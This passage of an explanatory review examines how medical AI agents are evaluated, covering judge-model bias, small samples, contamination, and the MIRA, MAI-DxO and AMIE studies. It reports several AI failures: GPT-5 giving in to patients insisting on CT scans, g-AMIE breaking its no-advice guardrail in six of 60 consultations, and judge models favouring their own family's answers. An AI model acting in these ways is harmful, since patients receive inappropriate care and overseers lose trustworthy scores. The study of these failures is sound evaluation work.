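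High agreement on one question is therefore weak evidence of high agreement on another. *AI Consilium* (2026) recommends checking any medical judge against physicians separately for every criterion. A judge's reliability also varies with the cases. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026), Claude agreed with physicians on one set of emergency cases slightly more often than physicians agreed with each other (91% versus 88%), but no general model matched physicians on all five sets. GPT-5 gave the highest scores of three judges on one set, but on another set its scores were 15 points lower than the physicians' scores.

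Reports of raw agreement therefore deserve some suspicion. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found a median agreement with experts of 83% across 13 studies, below the 90% in the invented example. *DischargeBench* has the same problem with ratings. Physicians and the judge gave most conversations a 4 or 5, so their ratings matched on the general level of quality but didn't reliably show which conversations were better.

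Checklist scores contain errors too. Gong and colleagues compared a panel of three judges with experts on 300 cases and reported F1 scores of 75% to 79%. F1 falls when a judge ticks items it shouldn't and when it misses items it should. Random mistakes would largely cancel out over thousands of cases, but a judge that is consistently too generous would raise the average however many cases there were.

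Adding judges doesn't necessarily fix this. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), all four model judges were more lenient than the stricter of two clinicians on 50 answers. GPT-5.5 alone passed 17 answers that this clinician failed. Accepting an answer when at least two of the four judges passed it only reduced that number to 16. Requiring all four to pass it roughly halved the number, but so did using Grok alone. With only 50 answers tested, a different rule could easily do best on another set.

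### Judges that favour their own family

A judge may also be more lenient towards some doctor agents than others. Pombal, Rei and Martins tested this in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), using HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of 5,000 health conversations with scoring checklists. They compared each judge's scores with the majority verdict of five judges from different families, after adjusting for the judge's overall leniency. GPT-5 gave itself more than four extra points out of 100, and the small model Gemma 3 4B gave itself almost 11. The Llama models showed no strong preference for themselves. The bias was greater on checklist items about communication and emergency referrals than on those about accuracy.

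The majority verdict can be wrong, so Pombal and colleagues also used programming tasks whose answers a computer can check. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to pass a failed item when the work was its own as when it came from an unrelated model, so clear criteria don't remove the bias. In a separate test of following instructions, a panel of judges from different model families reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it.

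A judge from the best model family should prefer its own family's answers, so that preference alone doesn't show favouritism. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared how different judges treated the same family's answers to general, non-medical questions. In head-to-head comparisons, answers from Yi models won 49.7% of the support from a Yi judge but 42.1% from other judges. The Yi judge didn't prefer its own family overall, but it favoured that family more than the other judges did. All four families tested did better with a judge from their own family, by between 3.4 and 8.4 points.

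One possible reason is that text from a judge's own family is more predictable to it. Judges in this experiment assigned about twice the probability, on average, to each word or part of a word in their own family's answers. Accounting for this reduced the bonus by 61%, though that doesn't prove predictability caused it. Pombal and colleagues found that the bias was more closely linked to a model's ability to recognize its own output than to how predictable the text was to the model.

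In the study by Peng and colleagues, all three judge models were also evaluated as doctors, and one of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash, also played the patient. Removing Gemini from the panel changed no doctor's rate by more than 2.7 points, which is reassuring, but they don't report the same check for the other two judges. An easy precaution is to exclude a judge when scoring doctor agents from its own model family.

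### What 15 cases can show

A score based on only a few cases is imprecise even if the judge makes no mistakes. If a doctor agent diagnoses 4 of 15 cases correctly, it scores 26.7%, but the 95% interval for its true accuracy on cases of this kind runs from about 11% to 52%. If it diagnoses 40 of 150 correctly, the score is the same, but the interval narrows to about 20% to 34%.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 never gave in during its 75 encounters with insistent patients, but the confidence interval for its rate of giving in extends to 4.9%, or about one encounter in 20.

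Researchers can't get around this by running the same 15 cases ten times each. The runs share the same facts and the same traps, so a model that misses a case once will probably miss it again. How much the extra runs help depends on how similar the results within each case are. Statisticians estimate the equivalent number of independent cases as

n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

where n is the total number of runs, m is the number of runs per case, and r is the correlation between runs of the same case. If r is 0.5, 150 runs are worth 150 / (1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 27 independent cases. If every run of a case gives the same result, r is 1 and they are worth only 15. The simulated users that Bean and colleagues tested came close to this, since they were nearly always right every time or never.

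GPT-5 gave in to insistent patients in 13 of 75 encounters, or 17.3%, with a reported interval of 10.4% to 27.4%. All 13 were among the 25 requests for a CT scan in the headache scenario, and it never gave in to requests for opioids or antibiotics. If Peng and colleagues had left out the headache scenario, GPT-5 would never have given in. The interval describes roughly what would happen if they ran the same three scenarios again, and it could be far too narrow for emergency patients in general.

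Repeated runs are still useful for checking whether a doctor agent gives the same patient consistent advice, since inconsistency is a problem in itself. To estimate accuracy on new patients, researchers should first average the runs within each case, then calculate the confidence interval from the case averages.

### Cases the model has already seen

Even a large set of cases can produce misleading scores if the cases were in the models' training data, a problem researchers call contamination. Developers train language models on text from the internet, which may include public exam questions, published case reports and their answers. A model that has memorized a case can name the disease without working it out. Outsiders often can't check for contamination because developers rarely publish their full training data.

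Turning an exam question into a conversation makes it harder to recognize, but the unusual details remain. Blisters, blankets and a bowel operation may be enough for a doctor agent to match the case to a memorized question and its answer. Memorization could also distort comparisons between written and conversational scores. *AutoMedic*, for example, uses six public question sets. If a model has memorized some of the questions, its written score is too high, and part of its drop in conversation comes from losing that advantage rather than from asking poor questions.

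Evaluators can look for contamination by changing a case so that the right answer changes too. If the man's blisters formed a painful band on one side of his chest, he would more likely have shingles. A model that still answers miliaria crystallina may have memorized the original case, though it could also be reasoning badly.

New cases protect better against memorization, but only temporarily. Gong and colleagues invented their patients, so the models they tested couldn't have memorized them. But the team has announced the release of the cases, so later models may be trained on them. To test those models fairly, researchers will have to keep some cases private or keep writing new ones.

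## How well do agents do when they can order tests and treatments?

In most of the simulated clinics described so far, the encounter ends when the doctor agent names a disease. In a hospital, someone then has to prescribe medicines, book any operation the patient needs, and decide whether the patient should stay. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature* in June, describes an agent that does all of this inside a record sandbox. The agent, MIRA (Medical Intelligence for Reasoning and Action), runs on GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

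According to Ferber and colleagues, MIRA diagnosed real patients' cases more accurately than physicians did, and its treatment decisions followed medical guidelines. The peer review, which *Nature* also published, is a better guide to the result than the abstract. The referees challenged these claims over several rounds, and Ferber and colleagues replied, often with new experiments.

### A hospital in a sandbox

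The sandbox holds the cases of 574 people from MIMIC-IV who were admitted to hospital through the emergency department. Each person has one of eight diagnoses: appendicitis (148 cases), an inflamed gallbladder (129), a blood clot in the lung (90), inflamed small pouches in the bowel wall (diverticulitis, 54), pancreatitis (52), urinary tract infection (49), pneumonia (29) or pancreatic cancer (23).

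MIRA has eleven tools with a total of more than 85,000 options, according to *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies*, an article in The Decoder. It uses them to examine the patient, order blood tests and scans, prescribe medicines, search for and book procedures, and admit the patient. The orders are in FHIR, a standard format for exchanging health records, so similar orders could in principle go to a real hospital's system. One referee, a surgeon, thought the fixed menus of options made the agent safer because they leave a language model less room to make things up.

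The patient agent has the record of how the illness began and developed, and a list of the patient's usual medicines. Ferber and colleagues tell it to use lay language, answer open questions in one to three sentences, and ignore anything that happened after the patient arrived. If the doctor asks about a symptom that isn't in the notes, the patient agent must deny having it. Some of these denials are probably wrong, since the real doctor may not have asked about the symptom or may not have recorded the answer.

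MIRA is instructed to ask one or two questions at a time until it has a full history. It then calls a planning tool, which is another set of instructions for turning the conversation and any results into a list of next steps. MIRA must carry out these steps and call the tool again, repeating until no steps remain. It has at most 20 conversational turns.

### From first question to admission

Ferber and colleagues give the example of a patient with a cough, fever and shortness of breath. MIRA takes a history, then requests a physical examination. Because MIRA can't listen to the patient's chest, the examination tool looks up the real doctor's finding of weak breath sounds on both sides.

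MIRA next orders a long list of blood tests. The white cell count is 13.6, above the normal range of 4 to 10, which suggests an infection. Creatinine, a measure of kidney function, is slightly high at 1.4, which could affect the doses of some medicines. Three results come back as "N/A" because the hospital never did those tests. One is D-dimer, which can help rule out a blood clot in the lung.

MIRA then orders a chest CT scan, listing the symptoms in a note and asking whether the patient has pneumonia. The report describes dense consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material) in the upper left lung. MIRA diagnoses pneumonia and admits the patient. It prescribes the patient's usual medicines and two antibiotics, with doses and instructions for each.

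The sandbox returns the earliest recorded result for every test, so the patient appears newly arrived and untreated. MIRA reads the original radiologist's report, not the scan itself. The radiologist has therefore already done part of the diagnostic work, and some reports may come close to naming the disease.

### The physicians

Physicians worked through 311 of the same cases in the same sandbox. The initial six were four residents (doctors still training in a specialty) and two specialists. The referees objected that a small, mostly junior group couldn't support a claim about "human physicians", and that none of the six was certified in emergency medicine.

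Ferber and colleagues replied that Germany has no such certification and that residents provide most daily care in its emergency departments. They also recruited four board-certified physicians with seven to eleven years of experience, who worked through all 311 cases. The new group diagnosed more accurately than the first but still trailed MIRA on most measures. One referee said this significantly strengthened the work.

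The second group makes it harder to attribute MIRA's lead to the physicians' inexperience. But four physicians are a small sample, and emergency specialists from a country that certifies them might do better. Only one physician in each group saw each case, so the four board-certified physicians averaged nearly 80 cases each. Unlike MIRA, some of them may have become tired or hurried.

The surgeon among the referees also objected that the task suited an AI better than a human. Ferber and colleagues answered that both sides had the same menus and that only MIRA had a limit on turns. But the setup was less familiar to the physicians, who typed questions into a chat window and picked blood tests one at a time from about 250, without the ready-made panels that let a doctor order a standard set with one click. MIRA could put dozens of tests into one order.

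The authors agreed to tone down their conclusions and told the referees that the revised text presents MIRA as performing "comparably to physicians", but the final abstract still says that MIRA outperformed physicians in diagnostic accuracy. That fairly describes the sandbox results, where a diagnosis counted as correct if it fell into the right broad category. Under the model judge's instructions, for example, "choledocholithiasis with possible cholecystitis" (gallstones in the bile duct and perhaps an inflamed gallbladder) counts as a match for an inflamed gallbladder.

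### A patient who remembers everything

One referee called the patient agent a "perfect historian". Its answers come from a summary that a doctor wrote afterward, when the story already made sense. The referee suspected that this tidy history inflated MIRA's scores, which is the idealized-patient problem described earlier.

Ferber and colleagues responded with a large set of checks:

- They audited all 933 conversations from the comparison (311 cases, each with MIRA and the two groups of physicians) and found none in which the patient agent revealed the diagnosis too early. In 31 conversations it mentioned results from before the visit, which a real patient might also know.
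- They tried to trick the patient agent 880 times, for instance by claiming to be the head of department or asking for a poem that hinted at the disease. It never gave the diagnosis away.
- They reworded 622 of the doctors' questions. The new answer was consistent with the original one 99.4% of the time.
- They gave the patient agent six new traits, such as severe anxiety, a firm belief that it was healthy, or speaking only French. MIRA's accuracy stayed about the same over 480 runs.

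The first two checks show convincingly that the patient agent doesn't leak the diagnosis. But they don't address the referee's complaint about coherence, because a patient can describe an illness far too clearly without naming it. The third result even supports the complaint, since real patients often change their story when a doctor rephrases a question. None of the six traits made the patient agent forget symptoms or confuse dates.

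One patient in MIRA's evaluation was taking 26 medicines, and MIRA recorded all of them after asking the patient agent. Few real patients in an emergency department could list 26 medicines from memory.

Ferber and colleagues also studied how the conversations flowed by having a physician and a language model each label 1,344 statements from 80 simulated patients as relevant or irrelevant to the diagnosis. For each of the eight diseases, at most 43% of the statements were relevant, and these were usually spread over the conversation. The patient agent therefore doesn't reveal everything in its first answer, but the history it gives may still be tidier than a real one, because the irrelevant statements include polite replies such as "Thank you, doctor."

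Finally, they argued that a tidy history helps MIRA and the physicians equally, since both questioned the same patient agent. That argument holds only if a messy history would hurt both equally. Physicians have years of practice with patients who ramble, and MIRA was never tested on such patients, so its lead might shrink. The referee accepted the new experiments but noted that only a study with real patients could fully remove the limitation.

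### Tests the hospital never did

When a doctor orders a test that the patient's real doctors didn't, the simulation has no real result to return. AgentClinic's measurement agent reports a normal result, while MIRA's sandbox returns "N/A". One referee considered the "N/A" unrealistic because a real laboratory would do the test.

Ferber and colleagues defended returning "N/A" instead of an invented result as a deliberate safeguard. To invent a believable result, a model would have to understand how the patient's diseases and medicines affect one another, and some patients took more than 30 medicines. A small error could mislead the agent in every later step. They also compared "N/A" to a broken laboratory machine or a spoiled blood sample, which force real doctors to decide without a result or find another way.

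Returning "N/A" is less misleading than making up a normal result. In the pneumonia case, a default of "normal" for D-dimer could have given MIRA an unfounded reason to rule out a clot. But the gaps occur where the agent departs from what the hospital did, rather than at random as they would with a broken machine. An agent with an equally good but different plan therefore gets "N/A" repeatedly, while one that thinks like the original doctors almost always gets a result. "N/A" also suggests that the real doctors managed without the test.

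The referee suggested a Wizard of Oz test in which a clinician would play the record system, supplying believable results and realistic delays. Ferber and colleagues called this an excellent idea for a separate study. They pointed out that results in the sandbox appear only after an order, with a delay of several seconds. That delay is short, and the patient's condition doesn't change during it, so the revision didn't resolve the objection.

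### Too many blood tests?

The hospital recorded about 36 different blood values per patient in the first 24 hours. MIRA requested 51.1% of them, and the two groups of physicians requested 28.3% and 34.6%. The first version of the paper presented MIRA's higher share as a strength. A referee saw it as a possible waste of money and wrote that an agent that is more accurate only because it orders more tests is not necessarily intelligent.

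Ferber and colleagues replied that MIRA requested a median of seven more blood values per case than the board-certified physicians did. They argued that blood values are cheap, that a laboratory can often measure many of them from one sample, and that some, such as kidney function, help doctors choose a safe dose. They added that MIRA did not order more scans than the physicians, and that scans account for most of the cost and potential harm. The referee accepted this reply.

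The figure of 51.1% counts only the blood tests that MIRA and the hospital have in common, so it doesn't support their further claim that MIRA ordered only about half as many as the hospital. In the pneumonia case, MIRA also requested D-dimer and two other values that the hospital never measured. A real laboratory would have measured those and charged for them.

To take such extra orders into account, Ferber and colleagues used a measure called the Tversky distance. It starts from a similarity score:

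similarity = matches / (matches + a × extra orders + b × missed orders)

The distance is 1 minus the similarity, where a sets how much extra orders count and b sets how much missed ones count. Suppose the hospital did four procedures, and an agent orders three of them plus two others. With a = 2 and b = 1, the similarity is 3 / (3 + 4 + 1) = 0.375, so the distance is 0.625. Without the two extra orders, the distance would be 0.25. For procedures such as operations, extra orders counted twice as much as missed ones, and MIRA still came closer to the hospital's record than either group of physicians.

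MIRA may order so many blood tests partly because of its instructions. Its planning tool is told to produce "a comprehensive list of lab values", including those that emergency departments usually take on admission, and MIRA must then order every value on the list. The physicians were given no such instruction. Shorter instructions might reduce MIRA's test orders to the physicians' level with little loss of accuracy, or they might remove its advantage. The referee had asked for experiments on this behaviour, but the authors instead analysed the existing results in more detail and proposed an agent to monitor costs in future versions. It is therefore still unknown how much of MIRA's accuracy depends on the extra tests.

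### "Continue home meds"

In the first version, MIRA and the physicians differed most in listing the medicines that patients already took at home. Hospital staff need to list these medicines at admission and decide which to continue. MIRA listed 94.6% of them and the physicians 5.1%.

A referee pointed out that physicians often just write "continue home meds", which is normal practice but scored zero. The planning tool's instructions forbid this shortcut and require a full list every time. The referee concluded that the gap mostly reflected how well MIRA followed its instructions rather than clinical skill.

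Ferber and colleagues said that they had asked the physicians to prescribe each relevant medicine, but agreed to count "continue home meds" and similar phrases as a full match. Surprisingly, this changed little:

| | Share of home medicines listed | Share of listed medicines that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| MIRA | 95.2% | 99.6% |
| Board-certified physicians | 12.5% | 98.9% |
| Residents and specialists | 18.1% | 99.2% |

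The shortcut explains only a small part of the gap, because the physicians usually neither listed the medicines nor wrote that the patient should continue them. Ferber and colleagues think the physicians were behaving as they would in a real emergency department, where they treat the urgent problem first and a colleague completes the list later. They cite one study in which compiling the best possible list took a median of 24 minutes, and another in which emergency physicians spent only 2.2 minutes per hour on such work.

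The authors moved the whole comparison from the main article to the supplement, and now say that it measures how complete the paperwork is and doesn't show that MIRA is clinically better. The referee's objection led to this change, even though the numbers hardly changed. An agent could still plausibly draft the list for a physician to check, but it would need a good source of information, and a patient agent with perfect recall is a much better source than most patients.

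The details of MIRA's prescriptions also usually matched the record. The dose matched in 95.6% of cases where the record gave one, and every required detail matched for 88.0% of medicines. Duplicates made up 4.6% of MIRA's medication entries, compared with 6.8% for the board-certified physicians and 0.7% for the mixed group.

A complete list can still be dangerous, so a board-certified physician reviewed 468 of MIRA's medication orders for 56 patients. He found no severe interactions, no doses unsuitable for the patient's kidneys and no conflicts with allergies. He did find lesser problems. MIRA prescribed the same anti-nausea drug twice for one patient. It correctly prescribed two blood thinners together for another, but didn't say that one should stop after several days. It also added a single dose of insulin to lower dangerously high potassium in a patient with diabetes, but didn't make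 clear enough that this was separate from the patient's usual insulin.

A referee thought 56 patients were too few for an agent meant to work by itself. The worry was reasonable, because finding no severe errors in 56 patients is compatible with a true rate as high as about 6%. Ferber and colleagues then checked the new medicines that MIRA started for acute complications and symptoms in all 311 cases, and again found no severe errors. A few of these medicines were unnecessary, mostly antibiotics for patients with a clot in the lung and signs of a possible infection.

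### The hospital's record as the answer key

The record shows what one hospital did, which may not have been the best care. A referee noted that the board-certified physicians departed from the record in 11.5% of their medication decisions, even with credit for "continue home meds". If experts disagree with the record that often, several treatments may be acceptable, and a high score may show only that MIRA imitates one hospital's habits. Alternatively, the simulation may not have given the physicians enough information.

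Ferber and colleagues rejected both explanations. They replied that the task was to copy down an existing list, so the choice of treatment was irrelevant, and that the physicians could have learned of every medicine by asking the patient agent. They thought the physicians had given the list a low priority.

The 11.5% is hard to reconcile with the final results, in which physicians listed only 12.5% of the home medicines and so departed from the record far more than 11.5% of the time. The two numbers are so close that the referee may have mistaken the share of medicines that matched for the share that didn't. If so, the figure doesn't measure how often experts disagree with the hospital's treatment choices, although the general point about using a record as an answer key still holds.

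The study compared new prescriptions with current guidelines instead of the hospital records, because the records date from 2008 to 2019 and some of the antibiotics in them are out of date. When the hospital's own treatments were tested in the same way, fluids and painkillers mostly followed the guidelines, but antibiotics did so less often, so an agent that copied the hospital perfectly would have lost points.

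The recorded diagnoses seem more reliable. A physician reviewed 90 of the cases using only information from the start of the visit and agreed with the recorded diagnosis every time. The perfect agreement suggests that the cases were fairly clear, and two referees also complained that the authors had left out ambiguous patients, who are a large part of emergency medicine.

Ferber and colleagues replied that they had excluded cases only for missing data. Physicians reviewed 600 cases and removed 26. In one of these, a patient with pneumonia had brought a chest X-ray from another hospital, but it was never added to the record. Neither MIRA nor a physician could fairly be expected to diagnose pneumonia without it.

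That is a good reason for removing those 26, but the main issue is that the selection was designed to keep only patients whose first diagnosis in the emergency department fitted the final one. This removed patients who at first seemed to have a different problem and whose real disease became clear only days later. An agent that settles on the obvious diagnosis too early would do badly on these patients. The remaining cases aren't all easy, since they include many people with several diseases and vague complaints, but they lack the hardest kind of uncertainty.

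All 574 patients also needed to stay in hospital, so the main test can't show whether MIRA can identify patients who can safely go home. In response to the referees, the authors wrote 80 more cases of pneumonia and lung clots, some mild enough to treat at home. MIRA admitted every patient who needed it. An agent that admitted everyone would do the same, so this result is useful only alongside the number of patients MIRA admitted unnecessarily.

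After the last round of review, the referees had no further requests, though one still described the reliance on old records from a single academic hospital as an inherent limitation. The authors also added a warning that GPT-4o may have seen MIMIC-IV during training, which they consider unlikely because researchers must register to use the dataset.

### Putting a price on each test

MIRA was not given the cost of its tests. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft made cost part of the score. They turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into encounters that begin with a short summary. At each step, the doctor asks questions, orders tests or commits to a diagnosis. A language model called the gatekeeper has the full case and reveals only what the doctor asks for. Each visit and test adds to the total cost.

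Microsoft built MAI-DxO (MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator) for this task. It makes one language model play a panel of five doctors. The first keeps a ranked list of possible diseases, the second chooses the tests that would best tell them apart, and the third argues against the leading diagnosis. The fourth watches the cost and tries to veto expensive tests that would add little. The fifth checks the panel's work for mistakes. After this discussion, the panel decides whether to ask another question, order a test or give its diagnosis.

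Using o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, MAI-DxO diagnosed about 80% of cases correctly at an average cost of roughly $2,400. Without the panel, o3 was about as accurate but spent around $7,900. The panel's main benefit was therefore to save money, which suggests that much of what a model orders on its own is unnecessary. A more expensive version of MAI-DxO reached 85.5%. Ferber and colleagues cite these results as evidence that an agent like MIRA could cost less without losing accuracy, and they propose adding a similar component to monitor its spending.

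The comparison with physicians drew more attention. Twenty-one physicians from the United States and Britain correctly diagnosed about 20% of their cases and spent roughly $3,000 per case. That works out to about $15,000 per correct diagnosis, compared with $3,000 for MAI-DxO.

But the physicians could not use search engines, textbooks or AI, or ask a colleague. They were also generalists, and the journal chooses cases that puzzle even specialists. A family doctor who met such a patient would normally look things up and refer the patient. The 20% therefore measures how well generalists do on these cases from memory, and is probably well below what the same physicians would achieve at work. MIRA's comparison with physicians is fairer, despite its faults, because its physicians faced common diseases in a setting closer to their own jobs.

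Nori and colleagues also had their gatekeeper generate results for tests that the real doctors never did, instead of answering "N/A". The results fit the rest of the case, so the man with the rash and sepsis would probably have a raised white cell count. This lets a doctor follow an unusual plan without running into missing results, and it avoids hinting that the real doctors never did the test.

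Ferber and colleagues object that such invented results are hard to check, especially for patients who have several diseases and take many medicines. The gatekeeper also has access to the final diagnosis, so the results it invents could make that diagnosis too obvious. Researchers could test this by having physicians review a sample of invented results without knowing the diagnosis, and by comparing accuracy in encounters that relied on invented results with accuracy in those that didn't.

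The prices cover visits and tests but leave out the radiation from a scan, the wait for a result, and the further tests that follow a false alarm. Every patient in the Microsoft test had a serious or unusual disease, so an extra test had a good chance of being useful. Most people who see a doctor with a headache or a cough have nothing rare, and a panel that saves money on journal cases could still order far too many tests for them.

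## Do the results hold with human actors, supervising physicians and real patients?

Neither MIRA nor MAI-DxO questioned a living person in these tests. Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) has held hundreds of consultations with patient actors and, in 2025, a hundred with people who had booked an urgent appointment at a Boston clinic. That makes it a good case for asking whether results from one kind of test hold in the next. The name covers several systems, though, because Google changed the underlying language model between tests:

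| Test | Language model | Patients | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | PaLM 2 | Actors, 149 cases | 20 physicians, by text chat |
| Disease management | Gemini (1.5 Flash for the conversation) | Actors, 100 cases of three visits each | 21 physicians, by text chat |
| History-taking under supervision | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Actors, 60 cases | 20 physicians, 10 nurse practitioners and 10 physician assistants, by text chat |
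| Clinic | Gemini 2.5 Pro, later 2.5 Flash | 98 real patients | The patients' own clinicians, working as usual |

In *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (2025), Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues tested diagnosis by having actors play each case twice, once with AMIE and once with a primary care physician, in random order. According to the preprint, *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (2024), each chat lasted at most 20 minutes, and both AMIE and the physicians had instructions not to reveal whether they were human. Fox News reported in *Next-gen tech outsmarts doctors with more accurate diagnoses and better bedside manner* that specialists rated AMIE higher on 28 of 32 measures and the actors preferred it on 24 of 26. A later study, *Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning* (2025), used much the same design for 105 cases that involved more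 than text.

### Three visits instead of one

Managing a disease over several visits means changing the plan as the patient responds. Two good doctors can reasonably choose different plans for the same patient, so management is harder to score than diagnosis.

*Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (Palepu, Liévin and colleagues, 2025) divided AMIE into two cooperating agents for this task. The dialogue agent talks to the patient and replies within a few seconds. It keeps a summary of the case, a list of possible diagnoses and the current plan from one visit to the next.

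To write the plan, the management agent searches 627 British clinical guidelines, reads about six in full, drafts four plans and merges them into one that cites a guideline for each recommendation. This takes up to a minute, which is too long for a patient to wait for every reply, so the dialogue agent uses the latest finished plan, which may be a few messages out of date.

Actors in India and Canada played 100 cases from five specialties. In each case, the same actor had three text-chat visits with AMIE and three with one physician. The visits were usually about two days apart, though weeks might have passed in the scenario. Between visits, the actor's symptoms changed and test results arrived. Some scripts had the actors withhold or misstate something. After each visit, AMIE or the physician filled in a form with their diagnoses and plan. Specialists then rated the forms and transcripts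 without being told who had produced them.

| Specialists' rating | AMIE | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Plan appropriate overall, first visit | 88% | 74% |
| Treatment appropriate, second visit | 85% | 71% |
| Treatment precise enough, first visit | 94% | 67% |
| Treatment in line with guidelines, first visit | 89% | 75% |
| No inappropriate investigations, second visit | 79% | 83% |

These figures are from the March 2025 preprint, and *Nature* published a revised version in June 2026. AMIE's lead in overall appropriateness was statistically significant only at the first visit, and the physicians' small lead in avoiding inappropriate investigations could be due to chance.

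At least one of the preprint's significance tests must be wrong. The preprint reports a probability of less than one in 1,000 that AMIE's lead in follow-up recommendations, 100% to 98%, would arise by chance. With 100 cases, that lead is two cases, and a difference of two would arise by chance about half the time. In the peer review file of *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (2026), one of *Nature*'s referees queried the same result and worried about the large number of comparisons.

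One referee also called a published example, a rare tumour of the adrenal gland, "really contrived" because the disease seldom presents so obviously. Another pointed out that Palepu and colleagues hadn't compared AMIE with an ordinary language model, so nobody could tell how much the two-agent design contributed. That matters to anyone deciding whether to build such a system or use the newest general model.

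### What text chat does to the physicians

In all of these comparisons, the physicians had to type, which took up part of their time, and they could not see or hear the patient. Alan Karthikesalingam, one of AMIE's developers, acknowledged in 2024 that having to type could have harmed their performance if they weren't used to it.

The forms may have lowered the physicians' scores as much as the chat did. AMIE's biggest lead in the table was 27 points, for stating treatments precisely, and its lead for choosing an appropriate plan was about half that. As with MIRA's lists of home medicines, complete paperwork is useful but is weaker evidence of better decisions.

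The guidelines also suited AMIE. The physicians had access to the same 627 documents, but a typical one is 30 to 50 pages long, and nobody can read six of those during a chat. The guidelines were British, while the physicians worked in India and Canada. A referee asked whether the physicians would have done better if judged by the guidelines they normally follow.

The physicians may have performed poorly in some cases. After the authors shared sample conversations, one referee, a physician, found that the human doctor in a rheumatoid arthritis case had jumped to a conclusion without asking further questions. Other physicians who saw the conversation were also concerned. The doctor in another conversation behaved much more normally. Two conversations are too few to tell how common the problem was, but a weak baseline would make AMIE look better than it is.

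The same referee tried AMIE and found it slow and clunky, saying that it asked many questions, like "a medical student without diagnostic abilities", instead of the few that would have narrowed down the diagnosis. This is one person's impression, and it conflicts with the ratings from the actors, who favoured AMIE far more often than they favoured the physicians.

To measure the effect of text chat, researchers would need to have the same physicians see the same actors both by text and in person. None of the AMIE studies did this. In the video study by Shah and colleagues, experienced physicians did better than a newer Google system at physical examination and spotting warning signs. This fits the idea that text holds physicians back, but the study also tested a different AI. Until someone runs that comparison, the text studies show only that AMIE is good at text consultations, which is much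 more relevant to a company that offers only those than to a clinic where doctors see their patients in person.

### The AI asks, a physician decides

Many countries allow only licensed professionals to tell patients what is wrong with them, so even an accurate AI may not be allowed to do so. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett et al., 2025) therefore introduces guardrailed AMIE (g-AMIE), which takes the patient's history but leaves the advice to a physician. The paper calls this asynchronous oversight because the physician reviews the case later instead of watching the chat.

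A consultation with g-AMIE goes like this:

1. The dialogue agent asks about the main complaint, other symptoms, past illnesses, medicines and family, until it can draw up a first list of possible diagnoses or reaches a limit on turns.
2. It asks more specific questions to tell these diagnoses apart, without revealing them.
3. It summarizes what it has heard, asks the patient to correct any mistakes, and explains that a physician will receive the transcript.
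4. Another agent turns the conversation into a note with four parts: what the patient reported, what anyone observed or measured, the likely diagnoses, and the plan. It also drafts a message to the patient.
5. A physician reads the note beside the transcript, edits whatever needs changing, and either approves the message or decides to follow up with the patient directly.

During the first three steps, a guardrail agent checks every message before the patient sees it. If it finds individual medical advice, it rewrites the message, up to three times. Vedadi and colleagues define such advice as any patient-specific diagnosis or recommendation about treatment, tests, referrals or lifestyle. Under this definition, g-AMIE could presumably tell the man with the rash that blocked sweat ducts can cause blisters, but not that his own ducts are blocked.

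Actors played each of 60 cases three times, once with g-AMIE, once with a physician who had only a few years' experience, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants examine and treat patients, often under a physician's supervision. All the clinicians had to follow g-AMIE's restriction and write the same kind of note. As scripted, the actors asked questions, including about their diagnosis, which tested whether the restriction would hold. More experienced physicians then reviewed the notes without knowing who had written them, and a separate group of physicians rated the results.

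| | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave no individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Ranked the correct diagnosis first | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Reviewer approved the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Good overall quality after review | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

g-AMIE broke the restriction in six of the 60 consultations, despite having an agent whose only job was to prevent this. It usually did so only once per consultation, and the physicians did so in 17. But a physician who answers a patient's question about the diagnosis is doing what physicians normally do, while the developers had tuned the guardrail agent on earlier conversations labelled for medical advice. If the law forbids an AI to give advice, the relevant comparison is with zero, and one consultation in ten is too many.

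The plans were weaker than the diagnoses. g-AMIE's plans covered only 38.5% of the next steps on the reference list, and the two human groups' plans covered 32.9% and 34.1%. A model judge produced these figures and the diagnosis scores. Model judges sometimes give higher scores to models from their own family, but human raters also preferred g-AMIE's diagnoses and plans.

### Did the supervising physicians improve anything?

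The reviewing physicians thought 40% of the sections needed edits that were probably clinically relevant. Independent raters saw much less benefit. They judged that the edits improved the list of diagnoses in four of g-AMIE's 60 cases and made it worse in 13. The edits helped more often when a human had taken the history, in 20% of cases if that person was a physician and about 17% if not.

Supervision may help most with something other than the diagnosis. For instance, reviewers often added advice to seek more urgent care, which could matter more than the order of the diagnoses. But the raters thought that in most cases the reviewers hadn't edited the notes appropriately. A physician's approval therefore makes someone accountable for the advice but doesn't guarantee that the review improves it.

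Physicians took about 60% as long to review a g-AMIE case as to conduct a full text consultation, but the consultation times came from the original diagnosis study, which had different physicians and cases. Typing may also take longer than talking in person to convey the same information, so the comparison may overstate the time saved. Reviewing g-AMIE's notes took slightly longer than reviewing notes written by humans, probably because g-AMIE's were wordier, and reviewers often shortened them.

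Vedadi and colleagues caution that the study doesn't replicate existing practice and probably underestimates what clinicians can do. None of the clinicians would normally take a history by text and then withhold the diagnosis. The nurse practitioners and physician assistants did better than the physicians on many measures, possibly because they were more used to working this way and had more years of experience on average. If so, some of g-AMIE's lead over the physicians may come from their unfamiliarity with the task, and practice could reduce it.

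### AMIE in a clinic

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE with real patients at a large Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center primary care practice in Boston from April to November 2025. The preprint came out in March 2026, and *The Lancet* published the study in October.

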